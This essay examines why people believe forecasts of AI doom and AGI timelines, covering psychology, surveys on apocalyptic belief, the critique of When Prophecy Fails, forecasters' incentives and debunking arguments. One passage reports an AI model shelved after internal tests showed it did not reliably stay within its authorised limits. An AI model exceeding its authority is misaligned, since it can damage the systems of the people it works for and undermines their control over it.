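Forecasts of doom may attract belief because they give the believer an important role. Someone who thinks the next twenty years will decide whether humanity survives can believe that she lives at the most important time in history and, if she works on preventing the disaster, that her own life matters a great deal. If this attracts people, believers should usually expect the end within their lifetime and think they can do something about it, while a distant end should attract hardly anyone. Astronomers expect the ageing Sun to make the earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, for example, and no mass movement has formed around that forecast. But people with good reason to expect a danger will also look for ways to help, so having a role doesn't show that they believe because of it. The explanation would have stronger support if people who left work on AI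 risk then lowered their estimates of the risk without having learned anything new about AI.

Others may believe in doom because it makes a disordered world easier to understand. A war, an epidemic and a rise in prices seem less random if all three are signs of an approaching end. *Searching for General Model of Conspiracy Theories* summarises research on a related kind of belief. Crises make people feel afraid, uncertain and powerless, so they try to make sense of events and become more likely to see conspiracies. If doom appeals for the same reason, belief in it should rise during crises and among people who feel they have no control. The role explanation seems to predict the opposite, that believers feel influential. Both could be right if people adopt the belief when they feel powerless and feel less so afterwards, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find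 out. Conspiracy theories also offer the comfort of believing that someone planned the disaster. A forecast that AI will destroy humanity by accident offers less of that comfort, because nobody is in control.

Bad news also holds attention. In a 2023 study, the psychologist Claire Robertson and her colleagues analyzed about 105,000 versions of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random as a test. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3%. The researchers counted negative words of every kind, so the result doesn't show that predictions of catastrophe attract the most clicks. Attention is also a better explanation for why some forecasts spread than for why people believe them. If gloomy forecasts hold more attention, the public should hear gloomier ones than a typical forecaster would give, whether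 or not companies use doom as marketing, as some critics claim.

Pessimists may also sound clever. In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published an experiment called "Brilliant but Cruel". She took excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same critic and edited each into a positive and a negative version (The Dish, 2014). The 55 students who read them thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent and competent, but less kind. Amabile's abstract, part of which appears in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, links the result to the idea that intellectually insecure people criticise to impress. It also mentions earlier research that seemed to contradict hers.

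If this effect carries over to forecasting, people should be gloomier in public than in private, especially those most anxious to impress. But Amabile's students judged criticism rather than predictions of disaster, and in debates about AI, the person most like her harsh reviewer may be the sceptic who dismisses a bold forecast as hype. Her experiment therefore gives no reason to think that alarmists show off more than sceptics do.

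The last explanation is mood. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton, who attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed", thinks temperament rather than technical disagreement separates optimists about AI from pessimists. Experimental evidence supports the general idea. In another paper from 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had just read a short newspaper story about a tragic death gave higher estimates of how often many other bad things happen, whether or not those things resembled the one in the story. So if mood explains pessimism about AI, pessimists should also give unusually high estimates for unrelated dangers, such as asteroid impacts.

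Hinton's case doesn't fit this explanation very well. He worked on neural networks for decades before he began warning about them in 2023, when he said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. A lifelong gloomy temperament wouldn't explain the timing, though a change of mood might. People are also often wrong about why they believe things, so Hinton's remark about himself could be wrong even though it is modest.

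### What Americans believe about the end of the world

No one has directly tested any of these five explanations on people who forecast AI. The closest evidence concerns the general public. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) examined what people believe about the end of the world and whether those beliefs go with different attitudes to real dangers. They first developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies of 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. It measures five aspects of a person's belief: how close the end is, how much humans will cause it, how much God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much personal influence they have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

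They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. The sample included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each participant also read about one randomly assigned type of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists the three extreme actions: spending 10% of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

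Felton reports that 28.9% of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better. The sample was religiously diverse by design, so its average may not match the country's. But the figure is not far from those in national polls. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) puts the share of Americans who think they are living in the end times at between 29% and 39%.

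Younger participants were more likely to expect the end in their lifetime, which makes sense in part because they have more years left to live. Suppose two people both think the world has a 1% chance of ending each year. The one with 55 years left to live should put the chance of seeing the end at about 42%, and the one with 15 years left should put it at about 14%. More surprisingly, the belief did not decline with age among evangelicals and seemed to rise among Muslims. These two groups were also the most likely to think that God would cause the end and to view it positively. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further away and expected nothing good from it, but they were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans would play a part.

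The table gives the main links between these beliefs and people's attitudes to the risk they read about.

| Belief about the end of the world | Attitude to the global risk |
|---|---|
| It is close | Sees more danger, supports extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Sees more danger, supports extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supports extreme action less |
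| I have some influence over it | Tolerates more risk, supports extreme action more |
| It will ultimately be good | Tolerates more risk, supports extreme action more |

Beliefs about human and divine causes thus went with opposite attitudes to action. This makes sense, because people can change their own behavior, while a believer may think it useless or even wrong to resist God's decision. However, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-time beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed, and mentions young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse could mean renewal rather than destruction.

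The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, because people who think the end will be good also support drastic measures against global risks. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the links between beliefs and attitudes held up when the researchers took account of conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. One possible explanation is that the researchers counted overthrowing the government as an extreme action, which someone who looks forward to the end of the present order might support whatever the risk. Comparing the answers for each of the three actions separately would help to check this.

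These beliefs explain some of the differences between people, but not most of them. StudyFinds reports that they accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate.

Such a survey can't show whether the beliefs cause the attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned the risk each person read about, but not what each person believed. Someone might support drastic action on climate change because she thinks the end is near, or she might think the end is near because she has read about climate change. A general sense that the world is dangerous could also produce both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about the end and see whether their attitudes change too.

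The survey also offers little evidence about why people believe in doom. StudyFinds reports that the beliefs were distinct from general pessimism and anxiety about death, which is some evidence against explaining them all by mood. There is more support for the idea that having a role makes doom easier to bear. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. PsyPost describes five studies with a similar result, in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more willing to accept end-of-the-world scenarios. But most AI pessimists expect neither heaven nor utopia after the catastrophe, so they lack this comfort.

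Billet and colleagues did not study AI forecasters. Only about a fifth of their participants, or about 280 people, would have rated technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. An engineer who estimates a 10% chance of disaster from AI may have little in common with someone who expects Christ's return, even if both would give the same answer in a survey.

### What believers do when the date passes

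If people believe in doom because it meets a need, rather than because of evidence, we might expect them to keep believing when the evidence turns against them. The most famous support for this idea is the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed she received messages from extraterrestrials through automatic writing, in which a spirit supposedly guides the writer's hand. The messages said that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

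No saucers came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided reporters now telephoned them, and the group, which had hardly tried to win converts before, began to seek them eagerly. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. Laughead had lost his job over the prophecy. Admitting that it was false would have been painful, and persuading other people would make it easier to keep believing it.

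In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) argues that this account is false and that its authors knew it. He used flying-saucer magazines of the time and papers of Festinger's that an archive had recently unsealed. The argument of *When Prophecy Fails* depends on the group having made few efforts to convert people before the date. But Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news since April, the group was planning a book, and Riecken wrote in his notes on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of the editors who received Laughead's first announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

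Kelly also shows that the researchers changed the group they were supposed to observe. Its members regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken said he was struggling with doubt, made a passionate speech about why he could not allow himself to doubt. The speech became evidence for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Such interference mattered a great deal because the group was so small. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the psychologists and their paid observers made up a third of the membership.

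The new belief did not last. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She kept channelling messages for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled.

Kelly's evidence makes a stronger case against the book than against the theory. Kelly treats Martin's statement as a recantation, but it could equally be a reinterpretation. Martin had sent her followers out to the garden to wait for saucers, and a person who later denies having expected any may be reducing the discomfort that Festinger described. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure, and that flaws in the study weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. Kelly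 anticipates this objection by arguing that only belief in the specific prophecy counts. By that standard the belief ended, though the outlook that had made it plausible persisted.

Studies of other groups give mixed results. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The Pentecostals came out thinking God had tested their faith, but they did not seek converts. Kelly also cites research on Jehovah's Witnesses, whose efforts to win converts suffered after predictions failed.

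He thinks scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse leave fewer traces. Suppose 100 groups predict the end and only ten survive their mistake. If all ten survivors leave records but only ten of the other 90 do, a historian will find 20 groups and conclude that half survived.

The Millerites are the best-known movement to survive a failed prophecy. William Miller, a Baptist farmer in New York State, read a prophecy of 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as 2,300 years, counted from 457 BC, and expected Christ's return in about 1843. When his final deadline passed in the spring of 1844, a follower named Samuel Snow proposed 22 October, and the movement preached harder than ever that summer. This fits Festinger's theory well, but what happened after October fits it less well. Many of Miller's tens of thousands of followers gave up. Miller admitted his error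 about the date but expected Christ soon until he died in 1849. Others kept the date and reinterpreted the event, deciding that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven on 22 October, a claim nobody could check. For several years some of them also believed that outsiders could no longer be saved, which gave them little reason to seek converts. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which grew from this group, now has more than 20 million members.

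A forecaster of AI doom whose date passes could respond in any of these ways. Moving the date can be reasonable, since a person who got one input wrong should correct it and recalculate. The Adventists' solution is more suspect because it replaced a testable prediction with a claim that nothing could disprove.

### Real dangers attract belief too

The main objection to all these explanations is that they apply equally well to true warnings. Before 2020, epidemiologists who warned of a pandemic had an important role, made good headlines and sounded clever, and some were no doubt gloomy, but the pandemic came. The Doomsday Clock, which Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us* reports is now at 85 seconds to midnight, is meant to be dramatic, but the nuclear weapons that inspired it exist. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet, who studies these fears,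 describes the world as facing "genuine catastrophic risks".

The long record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence against new forecasts of doom than it looks. People can only check a prediction of human extinction if it fails, so the record would contain only failures even if some of the dangers had been severe. The record does discredit particular methods, such as calculating dates from the Book of Daniel, but people who use a different method can fairly ask critics to examine that method instead.

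The appeal of doom makes the number of believers weaker evidence that doom is coming. If about a third of Americans would expect the end in their lifetime whether or not it was coming, the fact that a third expect it is no evidence that it is. The appeal would count against the warning itself only if it drew people to false warnings more than to true ones. People's attention to vivid dangers may have this effect to some extent, because someone who invents a danger can make it as vivid as she likes, while an honest forecaster has to keep to what she knows.

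## Money, status and the selection of forecasters

Most people who forecast AI in public gain something from it, such as investment, a salary, readers or a reputation for seeing further than others. These rewards can distort what the public hears in three ways. A forecaster may say what she doesn't believe. She may come to believe what she is rewarded for saying. Or she may judge the evidence as well as anyone but reach more people than her colleagues because her forecast is more exciting.

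Selection of this last kind doesn't require any forecaster to be dishonest or biased. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers expect AGI within twenty years and the other 70 expect it later. If 40% of the first group write about their views but only 10% of the second do, the public will read 12 early forecasts and 7 late ones. Early forecasts will make up 63% of the total, although only 30% of researchers expect AGI that soon.

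A company's profit from talk of AGI doesn't show whether its forecasters are insincere, whether money has changed what they believe, or whether the published forecasts come from an unrepresentative group of researchers. Internal documents can expose insincerity, as they did with American tobacco companies, which went on disputing that smoking causes cancer after their own scientists had accepted it. If money has changed what people believe, their private forecasts will be biased too. Detecting selection requires surveying a whole group of researchers, including those who never publish a forecast.

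### How promises raise money and create obligations

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts about technology affect the people who hear them, and mostly leave aside whether the forecasts are true. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Researchers promise that a technology will do something useful. Funders who like the promise pay for the work and ask for specific results by set dates. The researchers must then deliver those results or explain why they haven't, and either way they usually make new promises to keep their funding.

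Van Lente followed this process in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, in the growth of membrane technology and in the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. The television race is the closest parallel to AGI, because governments and companies spent heavily on it partly out of fear that their rivals would win. Japan and Europe backed analogue systems that lost to digital ones, but high-definition television still arrived. A promise can therefore attract money and create obligations in the way van Lente described and still turn out to be roughly right.

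Van Lente later helped to write *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial that presented this work as a field of its own. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, quotes one of the field's founding articles, according to which expectations attract allies, define people's roles and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". But she also shows that these sociologists use the word "promise" loosely, both for a commitment, as in ordinary speech, and for any hopeful picture of what a technology could do. In her example, a scholar on Twitter accused David Keith, who studies ways to cool the planet, of promising that these methods would be cheap and easy, and Keith replied that he wasn't sure what promise he was supposed to be making.

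Vinge predicted superhuman machines without undertaking to build them, so he had no obligation to anyone if they failed to appear. An executive who raises billions of dollars to build AGI by a certain year is much closer to making a promise in the ordinary sense, and has more reason to keep defending the date.

Obligations can also punish exaggeration. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's science research council that AI had not produced the major results its promoters had led people to expect, and the government cut AI funding. According to *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019), promoters often avoid such a reckoning by blaming a technology's failure on a lack of money, too much legislation or a society that wasn't ready, so nobody examines whether the original promise was credible. A company that misses its date for AGI can also say that it needed more computing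 power. This may be true, but the explanation is much more convincing if the company said beforehand how much would be enough.

### What researchers say and what they believe

For *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael interviewed people who had been through a cycle of hope and disappointment over xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, new methods of altering animals' genes seemed likely to stop the human body from rejecting their organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The trials didn't start that year, because overcoming the immune system's first reaction revealed further ones.

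Looking back, the interviewees explained the early optimism in different ways. One researcher said that drug companies had foreseen a huge market for the medicines that transplant patients need. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist for raising expectations, but admitted that he and many colleagues hadn't realised how long the work would take. His account suggests that people were honestly mistaken as well as exaggerating. But these are memories, and someone who once believed in a failed project may prefer to remember that others oversold it.

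The interviewees also disagreed about whether the same thing would happen with stem cells, which were then attracting similar hopes. The surgeon thought it wouldn't, because he knew of no comparable biological obstacle. A biotechnology researcher thought it would, and said that scientists keep overpromising because they need money, so "the pressure is to hype".

Brown and Michael explain such differences using the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who produce a piece of knowledge are uncertain about it because they see what goes wrong in the laboratory, while people who only use it are more confident. Opponents and outsiders are also doubtful, for their own reasons. Brown and Michael add that one scientist can occupy two of these positions, speaking cautiously as a researcher and confidently as an entrepreneur who needs investors, without necessarily feeling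 any contradiction.

If they are right, there may be no simple answer to whether such a person "really" believes her forecast. It would be more useful to compare what she tells investors with what she writes in technical papers. The trough also implies that people who work most closely on AGI should be the least certain about it. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 guide for readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, found that AGI researchers' forecasts looked like the most optimistic half of AI researchers' forecasts. We can't tell from those data whether people who work on AGI know more than their colleagues, chose the field because they were hopeful, or are speaking partly as fundraisers.

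Xenotransplantation has since revived. In March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, and American regulators cleared clinical trials the following year. The enthusiasts of the 1990s were wrong about the date by roughly three decades, but the technology was not a fantasy. Similarly, a critic who shows that money made AGI forecasts too early would still need a separate argument that AGI is impossible or very distant.

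### Critics who spread the claims they attack

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues that critics can help promote the technologies they attack. His essay "You're Doing It Wrong" describes "criti-hype", criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology's power but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful. A critic who warns that a social network controls its users' minds repeats what the company wants advertisers to believe. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* presents an interview with Vinsel that applies the idea to AI.

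His argument is most useful as a warning against counting the same evidence twice. If a company claims that its software will soon replace most office workers, and a critic warns of mass unemployment because of that claim, her warning adds no support for the forecast unless she has checked it herself. Critics may also gain from the hype, since a fashionable technology attracts readers. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since complained that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often study hyped inventions that few people use yet instead of ones that are hurting people now.

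Criti-hype can't explain every warning about AI, however. Good used the word "extinction" in 1998 and Joy published his fears in 2000, long before any company had such a machine to advertise. Their arguments may be poor, but they didn't come from corporate marketing.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven argues more broadly that belief in AGI works like a conspiracy theory, because the idea is vague and flexible enough to survive any number of failed predictions. The comparison is loose, since conspiracy theorists allege a secret plot and AI companies announce their plans publicly. Heaven's point about vagueness is stronger, because someone who never says what would count as AGI can always claim that it is close.

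Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* goes further and argues that people choose definitions to suit their economic arrangements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a strange measure of intelligence, but it suits a contract because lawyers can check it. Economic interests also needn't all favour an early date. Reaching AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI had a reason to announce it early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it.

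### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

Many critics think AI companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that some of the people most vocal about existential risk have helped speed up the industry. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay by James O'Sullivan, who calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He thinks it spreads because a rich movement has paid for it, and that universities lend it authority by publishing papers on AGI timelines. Andreessen suspects instead that established companies want regulations that new competitors can't afford to meet.

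Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy debates often treat AGI as "a marketing ploy", while the scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it as an entirely serious goal (quoted in Fisher and Severini). Toner had voted to remove Altman as head of OpenAI the year before, so she had little reason to help the company's publicity.

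If the warnings are only marketing, we would expect companies to talk more about the frightening power of future products than about faults in present ones, to stop warning when it costs them sales, and not to hold back a product that customers are waiting for. We would also expect employees who give up their stake in the company to be less alarmed than its executives, since they no longer have anything to sell.

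Several events in 2026 went against these predictions. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was bad publicity, because a business that delegates work to a machine wants above all to know that it will do what it was asked. Earlier the same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV (September 2026) reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested, and so forfeited it.

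A more ordinary kind of self-interest could still explain OpenAI's decision. An agent that exceeds its authority could damage customers' systems and expose the company to lawsuits, so a firm that cared only about profit might also hold it back, as a car maker delays a car with faulty brakes. On this reading, the fault is real, but the decision is weak evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI expects human extinction.

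The decision may also have cost less than it seems. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters described plans for a $30 billion investment in the company (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026). OpenAI can hardly have arranged the investment overnight, so the timing doesn't show that the safety problem attracted the money, but the problem doesn't seem to have ended the plan. A company can also advertise a model without selling it. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

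Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing for Anthropic. He could have expected to gain status in exchange for the money he gave up and still have meant what he said. People who leave AI companies with a warning do find an audience. KSAT (October 2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety...*, reported that recently departed employees were among the witnesses at a hearing in New York. The more serious limitation is that reporters write about the researcher who resigns and not about the colleagues who stay, so his case is weak evidence of what most people at Anthropic think. It is good evidence that he was sincere, but no evidence that he has estimated the danger correctly.

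Some of what companies did in 2026 fits the critics' view better. In February Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer (February 2026) reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. One would expect this of a company that issues warnings only as long as they require little sacrifice, but also of one that sincerely fears AI and thinks its competitors would be more reckless, so the change doesn't separate the two explanations.

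The evidence is compatible with the view that some executives believe their warnings of doom, benefit from them, and act on them less often when that would let a rival get ahead. The stronger claim, that the warnings are nothing but marketing, looks wrong.

### Whose forecasts the public hears

Grace expected published forecasts of AI to be earlier than typical ones, because few people bother to write a book about something exciting that won't happen for a long time. Her guide, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, compares surveys with public statements within groups of similar background, such as AI researchers. The dates in the surveys were between 0 and 23 years later than those in the statements.

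Grace called her check "very cursory", and since the range starts at zero, the effect may be small. When she didn't match people by background, the gap disappeared, and both surveys and public statements since 2000 had a median of about 2040. Even a reliable gap wouldn't prove selection, because the same researcher might give an earlier date on stage than in an anonymous questionnaire. Separating selection from this change in answers would require comparing each person's public forecast with their survey answer.

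The best-known early predictions of AI may have been unusual for their time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation. In 1973 Donald Michie published a survey of 63 researchers, whose median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years.

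AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares Michie's survey with the public statements in the database that Armstrong and Sotala used. Six of those statements date from before 1980, and all six predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole database. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Early public forecasters therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later ones, while Michie's respondents were not.

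Michie's questionnaire weakens this comparison because it apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. A researcher who expected AI in 35 years had to pick one or the other, so the true median may have been well below 50. But the answers were spread fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so many researchers rejected the dates their field became notorious for. Lighthill's report appeared in the same year as the survey, and the whole field lost funding over expectations that many of its members apparently didn't share.

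Selection also affects the record of failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions will have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Half of the failures will be ten-year predictions, although these were only a third of all predictions. AI Impacts uses a similar example to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who noticed that failed predictions looked much like the whole set and inferred that recent ones probably had the same flaws. Short predictions should be overrepresented among failures even if nobody's habits have changed, so the resemblance doesn't support their inference.

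Surveys have selection problems too, because people decide whether to answer them. When AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people they invited replied, or about 22%. If half the respondents to a survey with that response rate expect human-level AI by a certain date, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the others expect it, to 89%, if all of them do. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme. But a researcher who finds the question silly has less reason to answer than one who thinks about AGI every day, so if the surveys are wrong, their dates are probably too early.

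The choice of whom to ask can matter even more. At a 2006 conference to mark fifty years of AI research, 82% of those polled thought that human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. Three years later, in a survey at a conference on AGI, the median date was 2040. The two polls asked different questions, and Grace suspects that many people at the 2006 meeting weren't AI experts, but the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from who attends a conference on AGI. She estimates that this kind of selection could shift a group's median by a few decades at most. She also points out that people who work on AGI may be more optimistic because they understand it better, in which case some of the shift isn't bias.

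### What sceptics gain from doubt

Sceptics also have reputations and incomes to protect. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, observed that his colleagues remembered the field's embarrassing predictions and tried hard to stay respectable, for example by concentrating on "weak AI", programs that do particular tasks. After the Lighthill report, a British researcher had good reason not to mention thinking machines in a grant application. This pressure would lead researchers to state later dates, and possibly to believe them, since people who stop discussing a possibility in public may also stop thinking about it.

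Some people have built careers on skepticism about AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is known to the public largely for criticizing neural networks, and *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reported that he disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He has more to lose by conceding the point than an unknown researcher would. But he would have the same incentive if he were right, and his objections to a particular system can be checked against what the system does.

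Others have a rival method to promote. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). He now leads a company developing a different kind of AI, and investors have more reason to back it if language models are a dead end. But he made the same argument for years at Meta, even though Meta was spending heavily on language models. His current financial interest therefore can't be the source of his belief, though it may make the belief harder for him to give up.

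Companies can profit from playing down the dangers of AI as well as from exaggerating them. A firm that tells investors its software will transform the economy has an incentive to tell regulators that it is an ordinary product. Andreessen accuses executives of exaggerating the danger to profit from regulation, but he invests in start-ups that would bear its costs. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, which suits a company trying to catch up with its rivals. Yet he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat (September 2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Readers should judge this delay and OpenAI's shelved release by the same standard, whether they take such decisions as evidence of sincere fear or as public relations.

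Critics can easily find an interest behind any date once they have heard it. A forecast of five years attracts investors, one of twenty years comes due after the forecaster's career ends, and one of a hundred years sounds sober. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one participant suggested judging how far interests drive predictions by working out which date would serve a forecaster best, regardless of the truth. This test is fairer if the critic does it before looking at the forecast.

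Sceptics pass through the same filter as enthusiasts before the public hears them. Grace's exception for forecasts that are "fascinatingly late" applies to anyone who says that AGI will take centuries or never come. A journalist who has quoted an executive promising AGI in three years will look for someone to call it nonsense, and is less likely to quote a researcher whose honest answer is "somewhere between 2030 and 2100".

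## What the origin of a belief shows about its truth

A forecaster's motive for predicting a particular date for AGI does not show that the date is wrong. Critics can find a motive behind almost any date, and some of those motives are probably real. But rejecting a date because of the motive behind it is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it.

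*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) illustrates the fallacy with Karl Marx. According to one medical hypothesis, Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if that is true, it casts no doubt on his views, and anyone who wants to reject them has to find flaws in the reasons he gave. The same goes for Barrat's suspicion about Good and Bletchley Park.

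### Lewis and the bank balance

In 1941 C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the name "Bulverism" to a cruder form of the mistake, in which a person assumes without discussion that his opponent is wrong and then explains how he became so silly. Lewis named it after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his mother dismiss his father's point about triangles by saying he only made it because he was a man.

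Lewis's main example was a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can find out whether the balance is right only by working through the sum himself. The man's wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, when they may help to explain the error. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says that a critic must show that a man is wrong "before you start explaining why he is wrong". A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes him as saying that the Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while claiming the reverse for himself. Andreessen divides people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and opportunists, which is Bulverism unless he also shows that their warnings are mistaken.

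The rule works well for bank balances because all the figures are on paper. Some parts of a singularity forecast can be checked the same way. Anyone can redo the arithmetic behind Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress, given his assumptions. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 60% chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043 is partly a judgement, so arithmetic alone can't check it. Readers who can't check an estimate themselves have to decide how far to trust the person who made it. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) starts from the fact that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. When we rely on someone's word, it is fair to ask about her motives.

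### The debunking argument, premise by premise

Sometimes the origin of a belief is a good reason to doubt it. In Kahane's simplest case, a person decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Her belief is unjustified because the coin has no connection with the truth. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) describes someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis is not evidence about Maine's capital, but she should still doubt the belief.

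A debunking argument applies this reasoning to less obvious cases. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. X caused the belief.
2. X would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The believer has no independent grounds for it.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

Kahane uses only two premises because he treats the third as one of the conditions for X to explain the belief. In one of his examples, which satisfies all three, a doting mother thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would still think so if he had done the opposite.

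The first premise is hard to establish because a cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, asks why he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory both causes and justifies his belief. Kahane adds that every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this doesn't discredit relativity. For the argument to work, X must explain the belief so fully that the evidence can have played no part. A critic who shows that science fiction drew a researcher into AI has explained only why she looked at the evidence.

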